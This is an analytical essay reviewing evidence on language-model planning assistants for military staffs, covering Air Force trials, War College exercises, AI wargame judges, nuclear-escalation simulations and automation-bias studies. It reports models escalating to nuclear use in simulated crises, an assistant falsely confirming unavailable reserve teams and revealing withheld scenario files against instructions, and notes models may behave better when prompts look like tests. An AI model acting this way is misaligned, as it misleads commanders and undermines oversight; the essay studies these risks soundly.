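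The third experiment, in September 2025, came closer to testing the positioning of forces. Crews and tools had to produce whole courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the options the crews produced in about 19 minutes.

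Ohlund himself listed reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress, giving them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot under pressure and the best software did not. Some of this is a real advantage of software, since tired people also face unfamiliar problems in war. But 48 per cent is a poor estimate of how well an experienced staff would do its own job.

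According to Ohlund, the winning company had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated all the narrative text. Language models are usually meant to do this work. If the company's staff did it by hand, the 97 per cent measures only how well the rest of the system works.

The Air Force did not name the companies or identify which tools used language models. Henley's account of the third experiment discusses the risk of invented output from language models, so some of the tools may well have used one, but the record does not show that the winner did. The Air Force itself judged which options were viable. Its account does not give the standard it applied, the number of options, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

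The 97 per cent score is hard to interpret without knowing how many options the best tool produced. If 32 of 33 options were sound, the score would be 97 per cent, but the tool's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 84 per cent. With 3,300 options, the same score would be a precise estimate. This was also the highest score among several tools, and the highest score from several small samples usually overstates the true success rate. The Air Force did not report the other tools' scores.

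Even if 97 per cent of options are sound, a list of ten will quite often contain a bad one. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.97^10, or about 74 per cent. In practice the faults are unlikely to be independent, because one tool may make the same mistake throughout a list. If it ignores cloud, for example, it might recommend infrared weapons in all ten options. When faults cluster like this, the chance of a wholly sound list is higher than 74 per cent, but the bad lists are much worse, because the commander may have no good option to fall back on.

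Weather was the known weak point after the second experiment, and the third did not test it fully. The simulation could not represent weather properly, so people announced its effects, such as a closed airfield. Responding to that kind of message is easier for a tool than working out from a forecast that a missile won't detect its target.

The trials continued in May 2026, when the Air Force linked three tools from different companies. One identified what was out there, one matched capabilities to it and one generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes an air battle manager as saying the team completed five or six taskings in the time that one had taken. The analysis was still under way, and Ohlund did not say what share of the options were viable. Linking tools also compounds their errors. If each tool were right 97 per cent of the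 time and every step depended on the one before, the whole chain would be right about 91 per cent of the time.

The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) reports that another DASH experiment took place in July 2026 in an unclassified setting. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes government-owned software that lets competing companies' tools run together, so that the Air Force can replace one without rebuilding the rest. This could eventually help improve quality, because the Air Force could give two tools identical problems and keep the better one.

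### Calculation and space

Faculty at the US Army War College view language models much less favourably. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Scale AI's Donovan would guess a movement time from its database instead of calculating it. They add that it lacked geospatial reasoning, the ability to work with distances, routes and terrain, which made its movement tables even less reliable.

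The complaint is believable, but the evidence comes from one war game in May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff don't name the model that Donovan was running or count its wrong answers. They explain that the contract did not pay for further development, so the faults they reported were not corrected. Military Strategy Magazine extends the conclusion to language models in general, probably based on the same exercise, so it should not count as a second finding.

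Companies have released several generations of models since then, so the War College's result is weak evidence about what a good model can do in late 2026. Even at the time, it was not strong evidence about a model connected to the right tools. A route planner solves the trouble Donovan had with movement times, and Wilcox and Pfaff make the same point when they ask for an assistant that performs the calculations. The best tool in the Air Force's third experiment took account of fuel, time and routes in under a minute. It may not have contained a language model, but it shows that software can be designed to handle these quantities.

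Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a planning assistant at the Army's Command and General Staff College that, by autumn 2025, had a map graphic with a grid of letters and numbers, and tables of probabilities for missile engagements. The model could look up a square or a probability instead of estimating it. The grid shows which square a battery is in, but not whether a ridge blocks the battery's radar.

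Doubts persist about how well language models handle terrain. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, describes an April rotation at a training centre in Louisiana. His brigade had given every staff section its own AI assistant, and with their help it could send out a warning order in under half an hour. It did not use them to develop courses of action, because in Bell's view language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". He thought they could help test a plan that people had made.

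Bell's opinion deserves some weight because his staff used these tools under pressure and liked them for other work. But he was explaining why the brigade had left this task to people, so there was no machine plan to compare with the staff's. The article also doesn't name the models.

In February 2026, War College faculty gave four commercial models the oral examination that its students take, according to War Room's *Can AI Pass the U.S. Army War College Comprehensive Exam?*. This newer testing does not show whether a model can recommend where forces should go, because a model can discuss strategy well with three professors without being able to place a mortar. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, an article about the same test, calls for assessments closer to real military work. It also cites war games in which commercial models failed to infer the best explanation from incomplete evidence,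 a different skill from measuring a route.

The claim about calculation is therefore probably out of date, at least for models that can call other software. The claim about terrain is harder to judge, because neither Bell's account nor the 2026 examination tested it. A headquarters could test both claims in an afternoon by asking the system for fifty movement times that its own engineers already know and fifty judgements about whether one hilltop is visible from another.

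It should also check the log to see how the system got each answer. Suppose 45 of the 50 movement times are right, but the log shows only 30 calls to the route planner, all successful. The other 20 answers were guesses, 15 of them correct. The correct guesses were probably for ordinary roads at ordinary speeds. On a flooded track with a damaged bridge, the next guess could be hours out, and it would look just like an answer calculated by the route planner. An officer without the log can still check whether an answer is plausible by dividing the distance by the time. For example, a convoy that covered 60 kilometres of mountain track in 40 minutes would have to average an implausible 90 kilometres an hour.

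## Testing a plan against an opponent, and the risk of escalation

Once a staff has chosen positions, it wargames the plan in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. Someone has to judge the result of each turn before the next can start, and that judgment can determine whether the plan survives.

When the armed group slips past the ridge outposts to mine the road, for example, the judge has to decide how long it takes to clear the mines. The plan works if it takes one hour, but if it takes six, the trucks run out of daylight and the staff learns that it needs engineers beside the road from the start.

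In a wargame, a language model could play the enemy, judge the result of each turn or criticise the plan. An opponent is more useful if it tries something new in each game, while a judge should give the same ruling on the same facts. A critic has to contradict the staff when they are wrong.

If one model does all the jobs, a single gap can go unnoticed throughout the game. For example, if the model's output reflects an assumption that nobody mines roads at night, it will lay no mines as the enemy, rule against them as the judge and fail to mention them as the critic.

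### The staff college's judge

The Army's Command and General Staff College has tried using a language model as a judge. An instructor and two student officers described the setup in *Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal in February 2026. They gave a general-purpose model doctrinal manuals, the operation order and handbooks on what enemy and friendly units can do. They converted most of these into structured records, which the model could search more easily than whole documents, and told it to act as an impartial judge and analyst.

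The staff then played two courses of action. For one, it described every friendly action in detail, function by function. The model's rulings kept favouring the friendly side, and people often had to step in. For the other, the staff ran two copies of the assistant side by side, giving the first the same kind of detailed description and the second only the main effort and the key tasks. The staff found the second copy's rulings far more realistic.

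The officers concluded that too much detail had kept the model from weighing the rest of its material. A simpler explanation may be that a prompt full of friendly actions makes the model more likely to predict a friendly success. If so, the remedy is to describe both sides equally, and a short prompt that names only friendly tasks would still be lopsided. The staff could have tested this by describing the enemy's actions in the same detail, but the officers do not report doing so.

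In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to fix (keep from moving elsewhere) an enemy force of more than five companies. In the model's result, the battalion kept 75 per cent of its strength while the enemy fell to 40 per cent. The staff thought this far too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the model's answer was based on the aircraft and artillery supporting the battalion, all fully available in the scenario, and the effects that the doctrinal tables gave for them. The planners realised that they had been assuming, without saying so, that this support would achieve little. They reran the turn with weaker support.

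| Close air support | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The wargame was useful because it exposed a contradiction nobody had noticed. The written plan depended on the aircraft, but the planners judged the turn as if the aircraft would hardly matter. Once they saw this, they could ask whether the aircraft were likely to come and what the battalion should do if they didn't. A human judge with the same tables might also have exposed the contradiction, but a staff in a hurry may not have one to spare.

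The reruns show only that the model's rulings moved in the expected direction, although the officers wrote that the reruns proved its initial logic sound. The officers report no repeat runs with identical inputs, so the five-point gap between weak artillery and weak air support could be chance. Running each case ten times would have shown whether it was. If repeat runs of the original turn had ranged from 68 to 82 per cent, for example, a five-point gap would not be evidence of a real difference between the two cases.

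Even if the model ruled the same way every time and its ruling matched the doctrinal tables, that would only show that it had read the tables correctly. The tables give typical effects under assumed conditions, but the enemy may have dug in or spread out, or may have air defences that keep the aircraft away. The planners may have expected little of air support because it had arrived late in exercises, in which case their unstated assumption was better than the table.

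To test whether the model's predictions are realistic, the staff would need to compare them with results from outside the model. They could give it the starting positions of past battles, or of mock battles at a training centre where instruments record the hits, and withhold the outcomes. If the model predicted losses well in fifty such cases, the staff would have some reason to trust its prediction in a new one. Famous battles would be a poor choice because their outcomes are probably in the model's training data.

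### Critics and advisers

Staff can test a critic's work more easily, by making the suggested change and playing again. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, had a good opportunity to do this. They work for China Electronics Technology Group, a Chinese defence electronics company, and used models to write reports on simulated battles between a red and a blue side. They ran each of five set-ups ten times. The model picked out the figures, ordinary software calculated hit rates and drew charts, and the model then explained the results and suggested changes for both sides. Each report took one to five minutes.

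Three people and three other models graded the reports. Those written in several steps scored between 7.2 and 9.0 out of 10, while reports from a single prompt scored between 5.4 and 8.3. The grades covered accuracy, completeness, practicality and layout, with layout counting for a fifth. Zhang and Li do not report rerunning the simulation with the suggestions to see whether red or blue did better. So the result supports dividing a long report into smaller tasks, but it does not establish that the criticism in the reports was sound.

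Advice given during play can also draw attention away from the game. Price and colleagues, who ran their study of a guarded site with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tracked where their ten participants looked. In the busy scenario, people watched the map for an average of 312 seconds with the assistant and 386 seconds without it. They investigated 67.1 per cent of the fourteen threats with the assistant and 83.6 per cent without it, a difference of about two threats. They resolved about the same share either way, so the assistant seems to have reduced their awareness more than it harmed their results. The assistant filled its window with long sentences, so a better display might remove much of the problem.

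The assistant's answers are a worse sign for the role of critic. The site had only one armed team, but when someone asked whether more teams could be sent to a threat, the assistant confirmed that more were available. If an officer asks "we have a reserve for that, don't we?" and there is no reserve, a critic needs to say so.

The assistant could also reveal threats that had not happened yet, because it had read the file that scheduled them. The researchers changed its prompt to forbid this, but whether this worked seemed to depend on which model they used. In a staff wargame, a model that plays the enemy and also advises the friendly side would likewise have both sides' plans. It is safer to run separate copies and have ordinary software give each one only its own side's files.

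### Can a model play more than one enemy?

A staff would like to know whether its plan would work against both a cautious enemy commander and a reckless one. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on whether models can play such different people.

Researchers built a crisis game in which teams advise the US President. A US carrier group meets many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and each team recommends a response and sets rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the next move, the weapon has misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the team recommends how to respond to China's reaction. The researchers ran the game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write out the discussions and choices of simulated teams, playing 80 games for each set-up.

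Researchers described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist in one test and as an aggressive sociopath in another, but the teams' choices did not differ significantly. The simulated players also hardly ever disagreed with one another, even when the prompt emphasized the need to argue before agreeing. A staff that used one of these models as the enemy could therefore play many games and still test its plan against only one kind of commander.

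Newer models may be better at playing an assigned character. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and dramatic, with a style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated these words in its private reasoning and treated unpredictability as a tactic, so the profile did affect how it played. But Payne also found that each model kept its own habits whichever leader it played. A staff that wants several kinds of enemy might therefore get more variety by changing the model than by rewriting the enemy's biography.

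Payne's players were also uneven at forecasting their opponents, a skill that a staff hopes to learn by playing against a good opponent. In one game Claude was close to victory with two turns left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won.

### Escalation in simulated crises

A model that tends to make conflicts wider or more violent would be a misleading opponent and a dangerous adviser. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested for this tendency in simulated games where one model ran all eight invented countries. For 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten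 times from each of three starting situations: neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack.

All five models escalated at the start, and none later de-escalated by a statistically significant amount. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's escalation score rose the most, from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about one in 500 actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that situation, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. But about 7 per cent of actions were nuclear for GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. It once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

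A high score may mean a tense world with growing armies rather than a war. A peace move counts for −2, a show of force for 4, non-violent escalation for 12, violence for 28 and a nuclear attack for 60, so a country needs fourteen peace moves to cancel one violent act. GPT-4 averaged 9.8 in the neutral situation without committing any violent acts.

A later CSIS benchmark tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios, with about 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. Each model played a named country and chose from fixed responses. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, which matters to an American headquarters because it would be asking for advice from the American position.

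### Nuclear weapons in Payne's games

Payne's games are more recent and, at first sight, much more alarming. He ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a side threatened an all-out strike. No side used any of the eight options for making concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

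GPT-5.2's behavior varied most from game to game. In games without a deadline, it typically escalated no further than nuclear posturing, and it lost all four that it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it typically escalated to at least a threat of all-out nuclear attack, and it won six of eight.

These results are less alarming because only one model, Gemini, deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so only once. Payne's simulation sometimes raised a nuclear-level choice to a higher step, as a simulated accident meant to imitate the confusion of war. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a lower step and an accident raised that choice.

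The rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more escalatory step, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' steps, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear combat reduced both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. A side that offered a concession while its opponent held steady would lose more territory than if it had done nothing. The models received the changing balance of territory from turn to turn, so their failure to concede may partly be a sensible response to the game.

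The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the instructions to the rising power said that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited them when it threatened an all-out strike. Each deadline also came with its own story, such as fear of a first strike or a regime fighting for survival. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. That would require running the same story with and without a deadline.

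The sample is also small. Each model took a side fourteen times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so one game changes its percentages by seven points. Payne calls for larger tournaments and says some follow-up work has begun. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

### How would people have played?

Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues had people play their games. The 95 per cent figure looks extraordinary because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but human experts might also use them freely in a game where territory decides the winner and nobody dies. Without human players for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

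Lamparth and colleagues did include human players, and their results are less one-sided. They compared how often human experts and simulated teams chose each of 21 actions, and found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The newest model tested therefore resembled the experts least, which is a reason not to assume that later models will play more like people.

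Not every difference was a step towards war. In the first move, the simulated teams were more likely than the experts to order their ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new AI weapon, but only to pick out targets, not to fire by itself. In the second move, all three models were more likely to expand arms production at home.

Among the teams of human experts that had started with de-escalation, 65 per cent still chose aggressive actions after the misfire. The figure was 73 per cent for GPT-4, a difference within the margin of error, and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. Staff who see a model recommend a forceful response in such a crisis can't conclude that people would have recommended restraint.

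### The same question, different advice

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) used the same Taiwan Strait crisis but let the models write advice to the President in their own words, without a list of actions. This is closer to what a planning assistant does. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models the same question 20 times each and compared all 190 pairs of each model's answers. They repeated this 20 times for each model.

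Their software scored each pair from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. To learn what the scores meant, they altered some ordinary answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. All five models' advice on the crisis varied far more than synonyms or rearrangement would explain, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common.

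Part of this variation comes from the random choice among likely words, which a user can reduce with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. But the researchers found that rewording the question without changing its meaning could still alter the advice, and for most of the models this could have a larger effect than the random choice. Two officers who ask the same question in different words may therefore get different plans, even at a temperature of zero.

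The score measures how much the answers differ, not how good they are. Twenty experienced officers would also give varied advice, and a staff that needs several courses of action may welcome the variety. Variation becomes a problem when an officer asks the model once and treats the response as the answer it would usually give. Asking twenty times would show how often it recommends a blockade, for example.

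### From playing a president to advising a headquarters

Critics of military language models often argue that if models escalate in simulated games, they will push real commanders towards war. To support this conclusion, critics have to account for several differences between the games and real headquarters, besides the games' lack of human players.

The models in Payne's games and in those of Rivera and colleagues make decisions for a country. They must choose an action each turn, and holding back can put them at a disadvantage. A planning assistant normally offers several options with their risks, and can include "wait and watch" without any disadvantage. Lamparth and colleagues used an advisory setting, but they told the models to imitate a team of people. Their results therefore show how a model predicts experts would behave, which may differ from what it would recommend if an officer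 asked it directly.

The stakes in these games are fictional, and a model may write differently for a story than for a real crisis. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, but the countries had names such as Red and Purple. A model trained on novels, game manuals and Cold War strategy could easily continue such a text in the style of a thriller. It could also be more careful in a game than in real use, if it learned in training to behave well when a prompt looks like a test. Nobody can tell from the games alone whether they overstate or understate the risk of escalation in real use.

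The wording of a briefing can also change a model's choices in ways that are hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues compared briefings with and without the President's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often. It may have given the most weight to the first priority, which would be a defensible reading of the order, but a commander who added the priorities to prevent escalation would have got the opposite. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it chose to hold fire less often.

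The evidence is therefore weak that models will urge war on commanders, but much stronger that their advice can change sharply for reasons an officer may not notice, such as a reworded sentence or a different model. A deadline may also change their advice. Payne's evidence on deadlines is limited, but a headquarters has more reason to check it than any other part of his work, because military orders nearly always contain a deadline.

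### Fifty words of instruction

Elbaum and Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reply that simple precautions remove much of the danger. In July 2025 they repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment, using the neutral situation and a small model, Mistral-7B. They then changed either the temperature or a few lines of the prompt, and ran each version ten times.

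| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to balance aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The request to think about de-escalation added fewer than fifty words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. Nuclear actions fell from about six in ten runs to none when the prompt included it. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. They also expect the government to adopt the models whatever researchers recommend, so they think it is more useful to show officers how to control them.

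This is good evidence that escalation is not a fixed property of language models. Rivera and colleagues had allowed for this, calling their study a proof of concept and saying that other prompts could have made the agents more or less escalatory. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether users will take the precautions. A headquarters could make that more likely by having its software add the lines to every request, instead of relying on officers to remember them.

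The experiment was also an easier test than intended. Its designers chose Mistral-7B because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate more than the models in the original study. Yet without the fifty words it scored 6.37, below GPT-4's 9.8 and GPT-3.5's 20.9 in the same situation. The two set-ups may not be exactly comparable, but the experiment does not show that the same words would halve the score of a more escalatory model. Even with those words, Mistral-7B's score averaged 6.5 on the last day, well above its average for the whole game, so tension remained.

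Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent but not more sensible. At a temperature of zero, a model whose most likely answer is a missile strike would recommend the strike every time. The models in the CSIS benchmark ran at that setting and still differed widely in how far they escalated.

The size of the effect is also a reason for concern. If fifty words can cut escalation by more than half, fifty other words can presumably raise it. An officer could do this unintentionally by writing in the order that the enemy must be stopped by Monday, or that this chance will not come again. Elbaum and Panter did not test whether the software's standard advice about de-escalation would outweigh such a line.

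The lowest score is not always the best outcome either. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country could have lowered its score by managing the crisis well or by giving up something it needed. In Payne's open-ended games, for example, opponents learned that they could exploit GPT-5.2's restraint. In the port example, an assistant that always favoured restraint might advise against sending the second air-defence battery, and the neighbour might then decide that an attack would succeed.

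A headquarters can look for both faults before it relies on a model. It could give the model one planning question forty times, including a deadline in half of the prompts and varying the wording within each half. It should also give the question to a few groups of its own officers. If the model recommends patrols without the deadline and strikes with it, while the officers recommend patrols in both cases, the staff knows that the deadline is affecting the model's advice too much.

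## How commanders use the recommendation, and who answers for it

No matter how well a staff has tested its model, someone has to decide how much weight to give each answer. Officers may trust a good system too little to benefit from it, or so much that they approve its mistakes. The commander is responsible for the result in either case.

### Three ways to lean too hard on a model

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's advice over contrary evidence, takes two forms. Suppose the planning system routes aid trucks through a ford, and a scout then radios that the water is waist-deep. An officer who keeps the route because the system has been right all week makes an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to notice. For example, nobody checks the southern road because the system raised no alert about it.

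Anchoring happens earlier, when a first proposal pulls later thinking towards it, even among people who know it is only a rough start. If the model's first plan puts four platoons at the bridge, the staff may spend an hour arguing over whether to send three or five and never discuss asking the town's elders to negotiate safe passage. A colonel's first idea can have the same effect, but a model can produce a complete, well-written plan in seconds, before anyone in the room has formed a view.

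Officers can lose skills over months of relying on a model, even when its advice is good. An intelligence officer who has a model summarise every patrol report may get worse at noticing that a shepherd's story doesn't fit the terrain. The damage appears when jamming cuts the connection to the model, or when a summary is wrong and the officer can no longer tell. Junior officers might never learn the skill.

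Each of these problems needs a different test. To detect automation bias, a headquarters can give staff contrary evidence after they receive the system's advice and see whether they take it into account. To detect anchoring, it can give two groups different first proposals and see whether their final plans differ. To detect loss of skill, it has to switch the system off for a day and compare the staff's work with what the same people produced a year earlier.

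People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the reverse error in 2003, when mistakes in the Patriot air-defence system's automatic identification, and a habit of defaulting to its automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. A rule always to trust the machine, or always to distrust it, would have been wrong in one of these cases.

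### Two exercises at the War College

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that used Donovan. In the Pacific game on 18 July, Donovan ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using the model at the start because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

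The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

The half hour the team spent on a flawed plan looks like anchoring. The remark looks more like automation bias, because it came after the contrary evidence, though it could also have been an excuse. Wilcox and Metcalf don't describe a comparison team that began with an equally flawed plan from a human. People defend flawed human plans too, so the game can't show how much difference the machine made.

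On 1 July, students on a course for new Army strategists used a language model to help them propose US policy in a scenario involving a Chinese cyberattack. The model's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy they finally chose. It may still have moved them somewhat towards force, but finding out would have required a comparison group working without the model. At the end, the facilitator pointed out that the students had left out Taiwan, which did not appear in the scenario, their papers or the model's output.

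Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both exercises anecdotal. They still draw the sweeping conclusion from the second that generative models cannot reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about a problem that has no precedent. They argue that a model predicts from past data, that war regularly produces situations unlike anything in the data, and that the model must therefore fail when commanders need it most.

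Taiwan is a poor example of a new situation, because it is among the most discussed subjects in writing about the United States and China. A model trained on such writing had plenty of precedent for mentioning it. The model did not identify Taiwan as relevant, and neither did the students. If the omission proved that the model could not reason about new situations, it would prove the same about the students. The facilitator noticed the omission by comparing these students with earlier ones, which is also reasoning from past experience.

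The general argument also doesn't show that a model trained on the past is unable to handle anything new. Officers learn from past cases too, and both officers and models can combine familiar parts into a case nobody has seen. A college could test how well models do this by inventing a weapon, describing its range and weaknesses, and asking officers and models how an enemy would use it. Judges would then grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so even a clear failure by it would be weak evidence about later models.

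A narrower warning still holds, because a model that works from a staff's own papers may miss what the staff missed. The students would have been wrong to treat the model's failure to mention Taiwan as a second opinion. Wilcox and Metcalf say that no amount of prompting would overcome such a model's limits, but they don't report anyone asking it what the papers had left out.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

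Controlled experiments on reliance have used much simpler tasks. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, was described as extensively tested or still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

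People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with some background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge. The results for people with the most background are based on few participants, since three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background from 0 to 1. Changing an answer is not a mistake when the advice is right, so the rates measure reliance on AI more than error.

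In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. Those rates include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group.

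Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 to 45 per cent of rounds. This is weak evidence that people distrust good advice, or that distrust is a much bigger problem than trust, because the figure seems to include rounds in which the AI simply agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so one would expect about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The paper's total is 516. A cadet who was right, was told so by the AI and kept the answer would therefore count as having rejected correct advice. This probably happened often, since cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The study is still decent evidence about how people treat wrong advice.

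The reason the cadets did better is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues suspect the cadets' training but say they cannot prove it. The public got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but other explanations are possible. The public took the survey in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part.

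A staff officer cannot check a recommendation as easily as the cadet, who could look at the picture again. Nobody at a headquarters can look up whether the enemy will commit its reserve on Thursday. A written plan with reasons may also be more persuasive than a one-word label. But people do not always over-rely on these tools, since the civilians in Price and colleagues' study rarely used their language-model assistant.

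### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they ask a model. This is a sensible precaution against anchoring, but they did not measure its effect. The aircraft experiments don't show whether it works either, because everyone in them answered before seeing the advice, which left no group that saw it first for comparison. In the Pacific game, keeping the team from using the model at first did not prevent the trouble. But waiting is different from writing down a plan. A headquarters could test whether writing one helps by having half of its planning groups sketch an option before they open the tool.

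Cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser was "extensively tested" and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take the effect of the description as a sign of well-judged trust, but the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets learned nothing true about its quality from them. The result shows that future officers respond to assurances, which is useful if the assurances come from honest testing but dangerous if they come from marketing. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that states may put disproportionate trust in suppliers to deliver systems that comply with the law.

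Evidence is mixed on whether showing sources and explanations helps. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about an answer and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. By that reasoning, forty links at the foot of a plan would probably help less than one question the officer must answer, such as which report supports the claim that the ford is passable.

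Many sources recommend extra time to check the advice, but measurements of its effect are harder to find. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features of the aircraft, and the time limit applied to the first answer rather than to the review of the advice, so the results don't show how long a commander needs to check a plan.

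Neither the surveys nor the War College exercises tested requiring the software to present rival plans or requiring the officer to write down a reason to reject the first plan. Either requirement could plausibly reduce anchoring, but rival plans from one model may all depend on the same wrong assumption.

Wilcox and Metcalf also want planners' training to include breaking models, so that planners see the failures for themselves. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, indirectly supports this. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. This is a reason to plant errors in exercises, where they do no harm, but not to buy less accurate software, which could let more errors through even if officers caught a larger share of them. If a tool is right 99 per cent of the time and officers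 catch one in ten of its errors, 0.9 per cent of all its recommendations are errors that get through. If it is right 90 per cent of the time and they catch six in ten, the figure is 4 per cent.

### Does approval amount to control?

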